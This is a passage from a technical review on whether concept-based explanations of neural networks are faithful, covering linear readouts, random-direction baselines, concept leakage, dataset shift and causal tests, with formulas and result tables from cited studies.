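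Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, measured how the error of a local fit grows with the size of the neighbourhood around the input. They used tables of named quantities, such as medical measurements, rather than concept scores. For a neural network on a diabetes dataset, the typical error of a linear fit to the predicted probability rose from 0.015 in the narrowest neighbourhood to 0.192 in the widest. A piecewise-linear fit, which can bend at chosen points, reduced the error to 0.001 in the narrowest neighbourhood but only to 0.185 in the widest.

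The linear method LEMON, which samples points only from the neighbourhood itself, had an average error 47% lower than that of the standard method, LIME, across five datasets and three kinds of model. Letting the fitted line bend reduced the error by another 32%. Much of the error in LIME that seems to come from assuming linearity therefore comes from fitting the line to points outside the neighbourhood.

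A gradient, the most local fit, can have the wrong sign. In another test with the captioned photographs, *Cause and Effect* used all four combinations of animal and caption. The "dog" score increased along the direction for the "cat" caption in every image, although that caption counted as evidence against a dog in the network's decisions. A nonlinear caption detector gave similar gradients, so the linear detector did not cause the wrong sign.

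### Whether the loss is small near the output

Defenders of linear readouts can reply that a network with a linear final layer succeeds only if its last activations make the classes linearly separable. Earlier layers must therefore compute any interactions the decision requires.

The decision layer computes a weighted sum of activations, but this is not necessarily a weighted sum of the concepts on a given list. If a class is the XOR of $a$ and $b$, the last layer must contain a direction for "exactly one of $a$ and $b$". It may also contain directions for $a$ and $b$ separately, but a linear model that uses only those two still has an R-squared of 0. At the last layer, the interaction is a concept missing from the list, and adding it makes the sum exact, provided that someone thinks of it and can recognise it in an input.

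*Beyond the Linear Separability Ceiling* (2025) describes a related division in models that combine images and text. It suggests, based on plots of the activations, that concepts lie along directions, but that choosing which direction matters for a particular query takes nonlinear logic.

The evidence on whether concepts become linear near the output is mixed. Crabbé and van der Schaar examined a network that predicts deaths from prostate cancer, and linear detectors at its penultimate layer were 90–100% accurate at recognising the five grades doctors use. But in their three other networks, linear detectors fell furthest behind in the deepest layers, the opposite of what the reply would suggest. Training a network to separate classes doesn't require it to make a concept such as "striped" separable too. Later layers can also lose a concept altogether. In the scene network that *Cause and Effect*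 examined, the last-layer detectors for sheep, cows and elephants all responded most strongly to fields of dirt.

The results of Ghosh and colleagues give a rough estimate of how much the linear form reduces accuracy. For birds with the ResNet, the single linear readout is 12 points less accurate than the original, and replacing the linear layer with a logical formula recovers four of those points. The formula recovers four of seven points for birds with the vision transformer, two of 14 for the second collection of skin lesions, and none of ten for chest X-rays. By this estimate, the linear form accounts for less than half of the lost accuracy in three of the four cases, though a better nonlinear model might recover more.

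De Santis, Bich and colleagues (2025), in *Linearly-interpretable concept embedding models for text analysis*, provide a cleaner comparison, because every classifier received the same fixed concept scores from a language model. On seven of eight text datasets, a decision tree was at most 1.3 points more accurate than a linear layer. On the eighth, a set of drug reviews with two concepts, effectiveness and side effects, the tree reached 53.3% and the linear layer 47.4%. An interaction is plausible, since patients may forgive side effects if a drug works. On a dataset with 151 kinds of request, the linear layer reached 12.4% and three nonlinear classifiers reached 12.3% to 14.9%, while a classifier on the language model's activations reached 85.1%. Almost all of the linear layer's shortfall there comes from information that the concept scores don't contain.

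## High accuracy from meaningless concepts

A readout can be highly accurate even when its concepts are meaningless, because arbitrary scores can carry the same information as the activations. It can fail when its concept scores lack information that the network uses.

Suppose a network has two activations, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and gives a class the score $3a_1$. An analyst makes up two concept scores and calls the first "striped" and the second "has a bed":

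$$c_1 = a_1 + 2a_2 \qquad c_2 = a_1 - a_2$$

The readout $c_1 + 2c_2$ equals $3a_1$ for every input. If the activations are (2, 1), the concept scores are 4 and 1, and the readout gives 4 + 2 = 6, the same as the network's output. An explanation based on this readout would credit "striped" with four points and "has a bed" with two, although the names have nothing to do with the scores.

This works because the two scores determine both activations: $a_1 = (c_1 + 2c_2)/3$ and $a_2 = (c_1 - c_2)/3$. A linear layer on the scores can compute these combinations, so it can reproduce any linear head on the activations. This would fail only if one score were a multiple of the other.

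### Random directions

Srivastava and colleagues prove a general version for random concept vectors. Let $d$ be the number of activations, $k$ the number of random directions, and $w$ the weights of any linear classifier on the activations. If the analyst fits the best linear readout to the $k$ scores, its average squared error is at most

$$E(k) \le \begin{cases} \lambda_{\max}\left(1 - \dfrac{k}{d}\right)\lVert w \rVert^2 & \text{if } k < d \\ 0 & \text{if } k \ge d \end{cases}$$

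where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the variance of the activations along the direction in which they vary most.

The readout can reproduce only the part of $w$ that is a weighted sum of the $k$ directions. Because the directions are random, they capture on average $k/d$ of the squared length of $w$. The part they miss adds a variance of at most $\lambda_{\max}$ times its squared length. If there are $d$ or more random directions, they almost surely span the whole space and miss nothing.

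If the activations vary equally in all directions, the average R-squared for $k$ random directions and $d$ activations is exactly $k/d$. For a ResNet18 with 512 activations, 128 random directions would then give an average R-squared of 0.25, and 512 would give 1. Kumar and Ahuja found a related problem. Their completeness-style score was far higher for random concept vectors than for an explanation that was perfect by construction.

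### Why fewer directions can be enough

Activations rarely vary equally in all directions. Suppose a network has three activations, but the third always equals the sum of the other two. The activations then always lie on a plane, so two directions are enough to describe them. With $c_1 = a_1 + a_3$ and $c_2 = a_2 + 2a_3$, the readout $c_1 + c_2$ equals $4a_3$, so it exactly matches a head that computes $4a_3$.

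Schmalwasser and colleagues show how to reconstruct the activations in general, under three assumptions:

- The activations lie in a flat subspace with $m$ dimensions, so that $a = Uz$, where $z$ has only $m$ entries.
- The head is linear up to the softmax.
- The concept scores are $c = \sigma(Pa)$, where $P$ contains at least $m$ random directions and $\sigma$ is a reversible function such as tanh.

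The activations are then

$$a = U(PU)^+\sigma^{-1}(c)$$

Undoing $\sigma$ gives $Pa$, which equals $PUz$. The matrix $PU$ has at least as many rows as columns, and its columns are almost surely linearly independent, so its pseudoinverse recovers $z$. Multiplying $z$ by $U$ gives the activations, and the original head then gives the original prediction. If the scores are plain projections, every step before the softmax is linear, so a linear readout can reproduce the original prediction. If the scores pass through tanh, the classifier must also undo it, which a linear layer can't do exactly.

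Activations may instead lie on a curved surface with few dimensions. Schmalwasser and colleagues cite a version of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, according to which random projections approximately preserve distances on such a surface. The number of projections needed grows in proportion to $m$ but only logarithmically with $d$, and it is higher for more strongly curved surfaces. Recovering the original decision from these projections may require a nonlinear classifier. Real activations lie only near such a surface, if at all, so the argument explains why random directions can work but doesn't predict how many a particular network needs.

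### Random directions against named concepts

Schmalwasser and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100 with the activations of a CLIP ResNet-50. They drew random directions, scaled each to length 1, froze them, and trained only a linear layer to predict the correct labels. They also trained a linear decoder to rebuild the activations from the random scores.

As the number of directions grew, the decoder's error fell and the readout's accuracy approached that of a classifier without a concept layer. Readouts with named concepts did only marginally better than readouts with the same number of random directions. This held for concepts from labelled images, ConceptNet and a language model. The pattern was similar on CIFAR-10, bird photographs and a set of artificial images.

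The gap is usually much larger when each class can use only a few concepts. Srivastava and colleagues allowed five weights per class and compared random directions with the label-free method and their own method, VLG-CBM. The last two columns give averages over six limits from 5 to 30 weights.

| Images (network) | Random, 5 weights | Label-free, 5 weights | VLG-CBM, 5 weights | Random, average | VLG-CBM, average |
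|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (CLIP) | 67.55% | 84.05% | 88.55% | 77.45% | 88.63% |
| CIFAR-100 (CLIP) | 29.52% | 56.52% | 65.73% | 47.21% | 66.48% |
| ImageNet (CLIP) | 18.04% | 52.88% | 59.74% | 39.63% | 62.70% |
| ImageNet (ResNet50) | 41.49% | 60.30% | 73.15% | 61.97% | 73.98% |
| Birds (CLIP) | 25.37% | 31.35% | 60.38% | 40.13% | 66.03% |
| Birds (ResNet18 trained on birds) | 68.91% | 53.51% | 75.79% | 73.44% | 75.82% |

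In the last row, random directions beat the label-free concepts by 15 points. The ResNet18 had already learned to separate the bird species, and the linear layer could use the five most useful of 512 random directions for each species. CLIP had no such training, which probably explains why random directions reached only 25.37% with its activations. A random baseline from one network is therefore of little use for another.

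### Testing concept scores with a fixed rule

Testing whether concept scores mean what their names suggest requires images whose true concepts are known. Schmalwasser and colleagues used Elements, a collection of artificial images whose objects each have a shape, a colour and a texture, such as a red striped square. They trained a network on images with several objects, froze it, and built readouts that sorted images of single objects into 36 classes.

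They evaluated each set of concept scores with both the usual linear layer, retrained on those scores, and a fixed rule that gives the right class when the scores are correct. Unlike the fixed rule, the retrained layer can compensate for a wrong name. For example, if the "blue" score really responds to triangles, the layer can learn to use it as a triangle score.

The upper half of the table shows concept vectors learned from different example images, and the lower half shows detectors trained on the task's own images with imperfect labels. Concept accuracy is the share of correct yes-or-no answers about the concepts in the task's images.

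| Source of the concepts | Concept accuracy | Retrained layer | Fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples: the task's own images | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Examples: several objects, all with the concept | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| Examples: several objects, at least one with the concept | 89% | 100% | 85% |
| Examples: visually different images, such as abstract patterns | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Labels: correct, but with 25% random noise | 98% | 100% | 98% |
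| Labels: CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Labels: DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Labels: Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The retrained layer is almost perfect in every row, so its accuracy can't be used to judge the quality of the concepts. With labels from Grounding DINO, the object detector that VLG-CBM uses, the fixed rule is barely more accurate than random guessing (2.8%).

Concept accuracy is a poor guide here too. A detector that misses most concepts can still be right 85% of the time, because each object lacks most of the concepts on the list. Conversely, the second row has a concept accuracy of 70% but a fixed-rule accuracy of 99%. The detectors there probably ranked the images correctly but had the wrong cut-offs, which has less effect on a rule that compares classes.

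Schmalwasser and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between each learned concept vector and the vector obtained from the true labels. It was 0.96, 0.97, 0.57 and 0.47 for the first four rows, but only 0.02 for the detectors trained on noisy labels, even though those detectors were 98% accurate. Very different directions can apparently detect the same concept, so a low similarity doesn't prove that a detector is wrong.

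### A shift between datasets

The 21% result comes from what Schmalwasser and colleagues call covariate shift, in which a concept means the same thing in the detectors' training images and the task's images, but the two sets look different. The detectors recognised 98% of concepts correctly in images like those they were trained on and 77% in the task's images. Many post-hoc bottlenecks carry this risk because they learn concepts from a general collection such as Broden and apply them to other photographs.

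A bound from the theory of learning across datasets limits how bad the damage can be:

$$\text{error on task} \le \text{error on examples} + \tfrac{1}{2}\hat{d} + \Omega + \lambda$$

Here $\hat{d}$ measures how different the two sets of images are, $\Omega$ allows for the limited number of samples, and $\lambda$ is the combined error of the best single detector for both sets. Schmalwasser and colleagues assume that $\lambda$ is negligible. They estimate $\hat{d}$ by training a classifier to tell the two sets apart from their activations. If its error rate is $\epsilon$, then

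$$\hat{d} \approx 2(1 - 2\epsilon)$$

A classifier that can only guess has an error of 0.5 and gives $\hat{d} = 0$. A perfect one gives $\hat{d} = 2$.

This requires no concept labels for the task's images, which makes it practical. On Elements, the correlation between $\hat{d}$ and the detectors' actual loss of accuracy was above 0.9. For bird photographs and Broden it was above 0.85, but this is weaker evidence because two collections allow only four pairings of source and target. The estimate can also be high when the detectors are unaffected. If all the images in one collection have a white background, a classifier can separate the collections perfectly even if the background doesn't affect the concept detectors. $\hat{d}$ is then 2, and the bound on the average error is at least 1, so it doesn't exclude any error rate.

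Detectors can also fail on the kind of image they were trained on if the concepts appear in new combinations. Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026), in *CBM-Bench*, tested six kinds of bottleneck trained on birds, five of which identified at least 95% of concepts correctly in ordinary photographs. In synthetic pictures that replaced one attribute of a bird with another, the models detected the new attribute in only 28–34% of cases and recognised that the old one was missing in 50–61%. This suggests that they had partly learned to identify the species and predict its usual attributes.

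### Consistent label errors

The other failures on Elements come from wrong labels. Random mistakes largely cancel out over many images, but mistakes that depend on the image do not. If a labelling model marks a boat in every image with water, a detector trained on those labels learns to detect water.

Schmalwasser and colleagues derive a condition for when imperfect labels do no harm. Let $c^*(x)$ be the true label and $\tilde{c}(x)$ the label used in training. For a linear detector fitted with a standard loss and no penalty on its weights, training on $\tilde{c}$ gives the same solution as training on $c^*$ if

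$$E\bigl[(\tilde{c}(x) - c^*(x))\,a_j(x)\bigr] = 0$$

for every activation $a_j$. At the best fit to the imperfect labels, the detector's remaining errors are unrelated to the activations. Switching to the true labels changes the slope of the loss by exactly the quantity above, so if it is zero, the detector is already at the best fit to the true labels.

This suggests measuring the size of the label errors and their correlation with the activations. Errors from CLIP, DINOv3 and Grounding DINO all correlated significantly with some activations, on Elements and for the 50 bird concepts tested. Randomly flipped labels showed no such correlation.

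Strictly speaking, random flips don't satisfy the condition either. If a quarter of the labels flip, the average label is 0.75 where the concept is present and 0.25 where it is absent. The errors are negative on average where the concept is present and positive where it is absent, so they correlate with any activation that tracks the concept. The resulting detector gives less extreme outputs, but it can still answer accurately with the same cut-off. The measured correlations may have been negligible because single activations track these concepts only weakly.

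Correlation alone is also a poor way to rank the labelling models. The average correlation was 0.142 for Grounding DINO, 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3, and Schmalwasser and colleagues conclude that Grounding DINO is preferable because its average is the lowest. But under the fixed rule, the models' accuracies were 4%, 54% and 78%, which reverses the ranking. An analyst who relied on correlation would have picked the least accurate readout, although the comparison is imperfect because the Grounding DINO readout used a different training method.

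The 4% also shouldn't be taken as typical of photographs. Schmalwasser and colleagues attribute it to the difference between the natural images Grounding DINO was trained on and geometric shapes on a white background. Srivastava and colleagues found that the same detector identifies nearly all the concepts present in images of birds, but also reports many that are absent.

### Leakage without unfaithful concepts, and the reverse

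Leakage and concept unfaithfulness can both make a readout misleading, but they are different problems. A concept score is unfaithful if it doesn't track the named concept on the images of interest. It leaks if it carries information about the class beyond what the concept provides.

Suppose a "sky" score is above its cut-off in exactly the photographs that contain sky, but is slightly higher for beaches than for meadows. This score detects sky perfectly but also leaks the type of scene. A score that is random noise is unfaithful but leaks nothing.

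In the Elements results, concept vectors learned from the task's own images made no mistakes about the concepts, yet the retrained layer scored 0.56 on one published leakage measure, where 0 means no leakage. With concept vectors learned from visually different images, the score was lower (0.41), although those vectors were far less faithful. With the fixed rule, the score is zero by definition, however bad the concepts are.

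PartImageNet, a set of photographs with labelled object parts, shows how much accuracy leakage can add. It has 158 classes but only 40 part concepts, so the concepts can't distinguish most of the classes. Alshami and colleagues report that a classifier given the true part labels reached about 12% accuracy. Bottlenecks with continuous scores identified 98–99% of the concepts correctly and reached 71–75% accuracy on the classes. About 60 percentage points of that accuracy must come from information other than which parts are present.

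### Why a concept layer need not be a bottleneck

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that this is a flaw in how bottlenecks learn. Training requires each score to predict its concept but doesn't prevent it from carrying other information. If any score above zero means "striped", then 2.1 and 2.6 both mean "striped", and the difference between them can indicate the class. In principle, a single score could encode the whole image.

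Post-hoc readouts leak because a projection of the activations already mixes many kinds of information. Almudévar and colleagues studied networks trained from the start to predict both the concepts and the class. This joint training favors concept scores that also carry class information.

In two of their tests, the task was to identify an object's shape in artificial images. The concepts were other properties of the scene that are poor predictors of shape. The researchers withheld some further properties from the concept list and measured how much the scores revealed about them:

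$$\text{URR} = \frac{H(N \mid C) - H(N \mid C, Z)}{H(N)}$$

$H$ is entropy (a measure of uncertainty), $N$ is a withheld property, $C$ is the list of true concept labels, and $Z$ is the list of scores. A value of 28% means the scores remove 28% of the original uncertainty about the property, beyond what the concept labels reveal.

Their remedy adds a term to the training objective that pulls each concept's score towards +3 if the concept is present and towards −3 if it is absent. The table compares this method with an ordinary bottleneck and with one that passes on only yes-or-no answers. "Leakage" is the average URR for the withheld properties that Almudévar and colleagues treat as relevant to the task.

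| Bottleneck | MPI3D leakage | MPI3D accuracy | Shapes3D leakage | Shapes3D accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 28.1% | 99.9% | 18.1% | 100.0% |
| Yes-or-no answers | 28.2% | 24.2% | 18.4% | 29.7% |
| Remedy, weak | 10.7% | 92.7% | 2.5% | 100.0% |
| Remedy, medium | 6.7% | 46.0% | 0.2% | 32.2% |
| Remedy, strong | 0.0% | 24.9% | 0.0% | 30.1% |

All versions identified the concepts perfectly. The ordinary bottleneck classified the shape correctly almost every time, but accuracy fell to 24–30% when the classifier received only the concepts' own information. The yes-or-no version still has high leakage in the table because the measurement uses the scores before they become yes-or-no answers.

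A little leakage can be enough for high accuracy. With the weak remedy on Shapes3D, the leakage measure is only 2.5%, yet accuracy is 100%. The measure covers only the withheld properties, so the scores could contain information about the shape itself.

The remedy is less effective on photographs. On CIFAR-10, the strongest version reduced leakage only from 18.5% to 17.6%, and accuracy fell from 73.8% to 70.5%. On birds, leakage fell from 3.8% to 2.4% and accuracy from 77.6% to 73.5%. Alshami and colleagues also tested this method on PartImageNet, where it reached 72% accuracy. Since the true concepts allow only about 12%, the scores must still have leaked heavily with their settings.

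### Recent leakage measures

Leakage can involve the class or the other concepts. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) treats the first kind as potentially useful if the concept list is incomplete and the analyst controls it, but the second as always undesirable. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* introduces a score for each and reports that both strongly predict how a model behaves when a person corrects its concepts. Alshami and colleagues use the score for the class, called concepts-task leakage:

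$$\text{leakage of concept } i = \frac{\max\{0,\; I(\hat{c}_i; y) - I(c_i^*; y)\}}{H(y)}$$

Here $\hat{c}_i$ is the predicted score, $c_i^*$ is the true label, and $y$ is the class. $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If the true "sky" label removes 20% of the uncertainty about the class and the predicted score removes 35%, the leakage is 0.15. A model's leakage is the average over its concepts.

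This formula considers one concept at a time, so it misses information that only a combination of scores reveals. It also doesn't measure whether the model uses the scores. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) reports that the value for one kind of model is just 0.0017, because that model predicts the class from the image rather than from its concepts.

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) instead compares two linear classifiers, one that predicts the class from the true concept labels and one that uses the predicted concept scores. The leakage measure averages how far the second outperforms the first as concepts are added. This captures leakage through combinations of concepts, but errors in the scores can hide leakage. If mistakes about the concepts lower the second classifier's accuracy by ten points and leaked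 information raises it by ten, the measured leakage is zero.

In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025), Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues estimate the additional information in all the scores together. They tested their measure mainly on synthetic data and found that its stability depends on the classifier used for the estimate. In the Elements experiments, the measure hardly varied between the four sources of example images (0.0040 to 0.0048).

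These measures all need true concept labels, which post-hoc methods usually lack. Skirzyński and colleagues propose a test that works without them, in which a model's concept scores are replaced with the yes-or-no answers they imply. If the final layer uses only those answers, its predictions should stay the same.

Skirzyński and colleagues tried this on images of fictional robots, whose type follows a known rule based on their body parts. An ordinary bottleneck trained on correct concept labels lost no accuracy. Label-free bottlenecks lost 11.3, 7.8 and 5.2 points with three automatically produced sets of concepts, counting only the robots whose scores changed. Supplying the true concept values instead caused similar losses of 14.7, 7.8 and 5.2 points. They conclude that the label-free models rely on leakage.

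The test may overstate the problem. To represent "no" and "yes" in a label-free bottleneck, it sets each concept's score to the 5th or 95th percentile of that concept's training values. This also removes legitimate information about how strongly a concept is present, and may produce combinations of extreme scores that were absent from the final layer's training data.

The problem also appears in photographs. On 25 species of bird, a label-free bottleneck was 84.8% accurate, but only 44.5% accurate after the researchers replaced all its concept scores with the correct values. The same replacement improved a bottleneck trained on human concept labels from 39.6% to 70.6%. These figures come from a single training run. On skin lesions, the label-free version's accuracy barely changed (69.7% before, 68.8% after), while the version trained on clinicians' labels improved from 69.0% to 83.8%.

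### How well the controls work

A comparison with random directions is easy to run and needs no concept labels. It should use the same network, number of directions and limit on weights. For the ResNet18 trained on birds, VLG-CBM reaches 75.79% accuracy and random directions reach 68.91%, so the concepts and their training add only about seven points.

But beating random directions doesn't show that the concepts are faithful. De Santis and colleagues could replace VLG-CBM's concepts with random words and still get about the same accuracy as the network, because the method's concept labels already depend on the class. A fair control for such a method must put random words through the whole process, including the labelling.

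Limiting the number of concepts per class makes it harder for a readout to rebuild the activations. Srivastava and colleagues found that accuracy with random directions on ImageNet with the ResNet50 fell from an average of 61.97% to 41.49% at five weights. But this limit doesn't restrict what each score contains, and one score that responds only to a single species is enough to identify that species.

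Yes-or-no scores remove the small differences that can carry hidden information in continuous scores. On PartImageNet, bottlenecks with yes-or-no scores reached 9–10% accuracy, close to the 12% that the true concepts allow, and Alshami and colleagues measured almost no leakage. But on Pascal-Part, another collection with labelled parts, their accuracy was 52–70%, compared with 80–83% for continuous scores. Some of that difference may be leakage, and some may be useful information about how certain or pronounced a concept is.

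Even yes-or-no answers can leak information about the class if there are enough of them. Forty answers have about a trillion possible combinations, far more than the 158 classes of PartImageNet. If a detector's mistakes depend on the class, the final layer can learn to use the pattern of mistakes. Random directions also keep much of their information when reduced to yes or no, because each answer indicates which side of a plane the activations lie on.

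A fixed rule is the strictest of these controls because it can't adapt to wrong scores. It is practical when the rule is known in advance, as with a medical checklist. Otherwise, an analyst can fit the final layer to true concept labels, then apply it unchanged to the predicted scores. This requires labelled images, and accuracy will be low if the concepts are incomplete, even if they are faithful. A fixed rule can also tolerate some errors. In the Elements test, it was 99% accurate with detectors that were right about only 70% of the concepts, so it is worth also checking the individual concepts on images like those the readout will be used for.

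## Whether the same outputs mean the same reasons

Even if every concept score tracks the concept it is named after, a readout that matches a network may not share the network's reasons. The usual argument from outputs to reasons has three steps:

1. The readout gives nearly the same outputs as the network.
2. The readout's weights show which concepts matter to the readout.
3. Therefore, the weights show which concepts matter to the network.

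An analyst can check whether the linear model matches the network's decision layer by comparing their outputs on new inputs. The linear model relies on human concepts by construction, because it is only a weighted sum of them. Concluding that the network relies on the same concepts requires assuming that every model with those outputs does. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how neural networks work internally, points out that two networks can give the same output while using different internal algorithms.

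### Concepts that always occur together

Suppose beds and pillows always appear together in a collection of photographs. A network gives "bedroom" a score of 1 when both are present and 0 when neither is. The table shows three readouts with different weights for bed and pillow.

| Weights (bed, pillow) | Both | Neither | Bed only | Pillow only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
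| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

All three match the network perfectly on this collection, but they put the weight on the bed, the pillow, or both equally. Any two weights that add up to 1 fit just as well, even (3, −2), which makes a pillow count against a bedroom. More photographs of the same kind wouldn't help. The analyst needs a photograph showing a bed without a pillow, or a pillow without a bed.

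Without such photographs, the weights depend on the fitting procedure. The absolute values of the weights add up to 1 in all three rows, so ELUDE's penalty is the same for each. A penalty on squared weights is smallest for the even split, because 0.5² + 0.5² is only 0.5. An analyst might then conclude that the network relies equally on beds and pillows, when the equal weights come entirely from the penalty.

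The problem remains if the two concepts usually, but not always, appear together. Suppose the network uses only the bed, and 2% of photographs show a bed without a pillow or a pillow without a bed. A readout that uses only the pillow still matches the network on 98% of photographs. In a test set of 1,000 photographs, only 20 reveal the mistake, and a few labelling errors could hide it.

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define a concept's influence in a way that avoids this ambiguity:

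$$\text{CaCE}(C, f) = E[f(x) \mid do(C = 1)] - E[f(x) \mid do(C = 0)]$$

The symbol $do$ means that someone changes the concept and leaves everything else in the image alone. This differs from comparing photographs with and without a pillow, because those photographs also differ in whether they contain a bed.

They tested the definition on images of a single red or green bar, which a network had to classify as horizontal or vertical. In the training images, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. When they switched the colour of a bar, the network's prediction stayed the same, so the causal effect of colour was zero. But TCAV, the concept-vector method of Kim and colleagues, gave colour the highest possible score, 1.0. When colour and orientation were unrelated in the training images, TCAV correctly gave colour a score of zero.

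Ordinary photographs are harder to edit. Goyal and colleagues trained a generative model to produce pairs of images that differ in one concept, but they warn that such a model can learn the same correlations. If bicycles usually appear with cars, it may add a car when asked for a bicycle.

### Missing concepts and different datasets

The coloured bars also illustrate the effect of leaving an important concept off the list. Suppose the network gives vertical bars a score of 1 and horizontal bars a score of 0, and the analyst has labels for colour but not for orientation. Vertical bars make up 90% of the green bars and 10% of the red ones, so a linear readout gives "green" a weight of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the analyst adds orientation to the list, the weight of "green" falls to zero.

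In general, suppose the network's score is $\beta_1 c_1 + \beta_2 c_2$ plus a constant, and the analyst leaves out $c_2$. If $c_1$ is a yes-or-no concept, least squares gives it the weight

$$\beta_1 + \beta_2\,\bigl(E[c_2 \mid c_1 = 1] - E[c_2 \mid c_1 = 0]\bigr)$$

The term in brackets depends on the photographs and not on the network. Take a network that adds 2 points for a bed and ignores pillows, and an analyst who has labels only for pillows:

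| Collection | Beds among photographs with pillows | Beds among photographs without pillows | Weight of "pillow" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel rooms | 90% | 10% | 1.6 |
| Furniture shops | 50% | 30% | 0.4 |

The network is the same in both rows, but pillows seem four times as important in the hotel photographs.

This may explain why Ramaswamy and colleagues found such different top concepts for the same scene network when they used ADE20k and Pascal. For a legislative chamber, for example, the top concepts were seat, chair, pedestal, flag and witness stand on ADE20k, but microphone, book and paper on Pascal. The two datasets also have different labels, so a concept may be missing from one list only because that dataset has no label for it.

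Concept vectors also depend on the collection. Ramaswamy and colleagues learned vectors for the same 32 concepts from each collection. The detectors worked reasonably well, ranking a random image with the concept above one without it about 90% of the time on average. But the two vectors for a concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08, and the similarity for "rock" was slightly negative. The researchers also used a published method to name individual activations, and 60 of the 123 activations got very different names from the two collections. One was named "pool table" using ADE20k and "horse" using Pascal.

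They conclude that such explanations apply only to images like those used to produce them. Each readout could still accurately summarize how the network's labels vary with the concepts in its own collection. But if the two readouts disagree, at least one can't be a full account of how the network decides.

### Testing predicted effects on edited reviews

Text is easier to edit than photographs. Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, had people rewrite restaurant reviews to change the verdict on food, service, ambiance or noise while keeping the rest the same. For example, an editor might turn "excellent lobster" into "terrible lobster" and leave a complaint about a rude waiter untouched. They expanded 2,299 original reviews into a collection of 15,089 texts. Five people checked each text, and in 99% of the edits a majority agreed that the aspect had changed as intended.

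They then trained several networks to predict a review's overall rating, from one to five stars, and ran them on both versions of each review. For the language model BERT, changing the review's opinion of the food from negative to positive raised the predicted rating by 1.90 stars on average. The same change raised it by 1.42 stars for service, 1.27 for ambiance and 0.75 for noise. These differences directly measure how much each concept affects the network's predictions, so explanation methods can be checked against them.

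The table shows how well several methods predicted the effects of individual edits on BERT's five output probabilities. The direction error is 0 if the predicted change points the same way as the actual one, 1 if the two are unrelated, and 2 if they are opposite. The overall error also accounts for the size of the change. Lower is better in both columns.

| Method | Overall error | Direction error |
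|---|---|---|
| Random prediction | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Concept vectors and gradients (TCAV) | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| ConceptSHAP | 1.25 | 1.11 |
| Average difference between reviews with each label | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Removing the concept from the activations (INLP) | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Another review with the desired labels | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Linear readout | 0.74 | 0.63 |

ConceptSHAP, from Yeh and colleagues, divides completeness among the concepts. The four concepts had a completeness above 0.9 for every network, so their scores contained nearly all the information needed to predict the rating. But for BERT, ConceptSHAP's predictions of what would happen if a concept changed were worse than random ones. Completeness was also measured with a trained two-layer network, so a weighted sum of the same scores might not have done as well.

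The comparison is somewhat unfair to ConceptSHAP and TCAV, because neither received information about whether an edit made the food better or worse. A method that predicts the same change in both cases will be right in one and predict the opposite of the true change in the other, so its direction error averages 1. INLP didn't receive this information either, but its direction error for BERT was 0.59.

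A simple baseline that looks up another review did surprisingly well. To predict how the network's output would change if a review's verdict on the food became negative, it finds a real review with a negative verdict on the food and the same verdicts on everything else, then compares the network's outputs for the two reviews. Abraham and colleagues take this result as a sign that the field needs better explanation methods.

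The linear readout is a logistic regression trained to predict the network's output from the four labels. It had the lowest overall error for all four networks on the five-star task, which supports using readouts to estimate causal effects. It probably did better than the average difference because it accounts for the other three aspects. When the networks only sorted reviews into positive and negative, looking up another review was more accurate. For BERT, that method had an overall error of 0.19, compared with 0.31 for the readout.

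Restaurant reviews suit a readout well because four aspects cover most of what determines the rating, and a review can easily praise the food while criticising the service. Even so, the overall error of 0.74 isn't far below the 0.94 of random predictions. A method that receives only labels will inevitably make some error, since "inedible lobster" and "slightly dry lobster" are both negative but may affect the network differently.

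*LIBERTy* (2026) extends this kind of test to detecting disease, screening job applications and predicting workplace violence. It specifies which concepts influence which others, so changing one concept can also change those that depend on it. It finds substantial room for improvement in concept-based explanations across five models.

### Changing a concept inside the network

Edited reviews show that a concept affects the output, but not that a particular concept vector contributes to that effect. To test the vector, an analyst has to change the activations. *Concept Bottleneck Models* points out that an accurate concept detector isn't enough for this. The detector may show whether the activations indicate a bone spur in an X-ray, but not how to change them so that only the bone spur disappears. The paper calls concept-based explanations that lack such a test "suggestive but fraught".

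For example, suppose a network has two activations, the detector for "bone spur" computes $a_1 + a_2$, and the head computes $3a_1$. There are many ways to raise the detector's output by 1:

| Change to the activations | Detector | Head |
|---|---|---|
| Add 1 to $a_1$ | +1 | +3 |
| Add 1 to $a_2$ | +1 | 0 |
| Add 0.5 to each | +1 | +1.5 |

The concept can seem important or irrelevant depending on the edit, although the network and the detector stay the same.

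Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, choose the smallest edit that makes the detector agree with the desired concept values. If $a$ is the vector of original activations, $q$ the detector and $c'$ the list of desired values, the new activations $a'$ minimise

$$\lambda\,\mathcal{L}(q(a'), c') + d(a, a')$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the detector's output is from the desired values, and $d$ measures the size of the edit. The original head then makes a new prediction from $a'$. If the network uses the concepts, supplying their true values should make its predictions more accurate. Laguna and colleagues call the resulting drop in prediction error intervenability.

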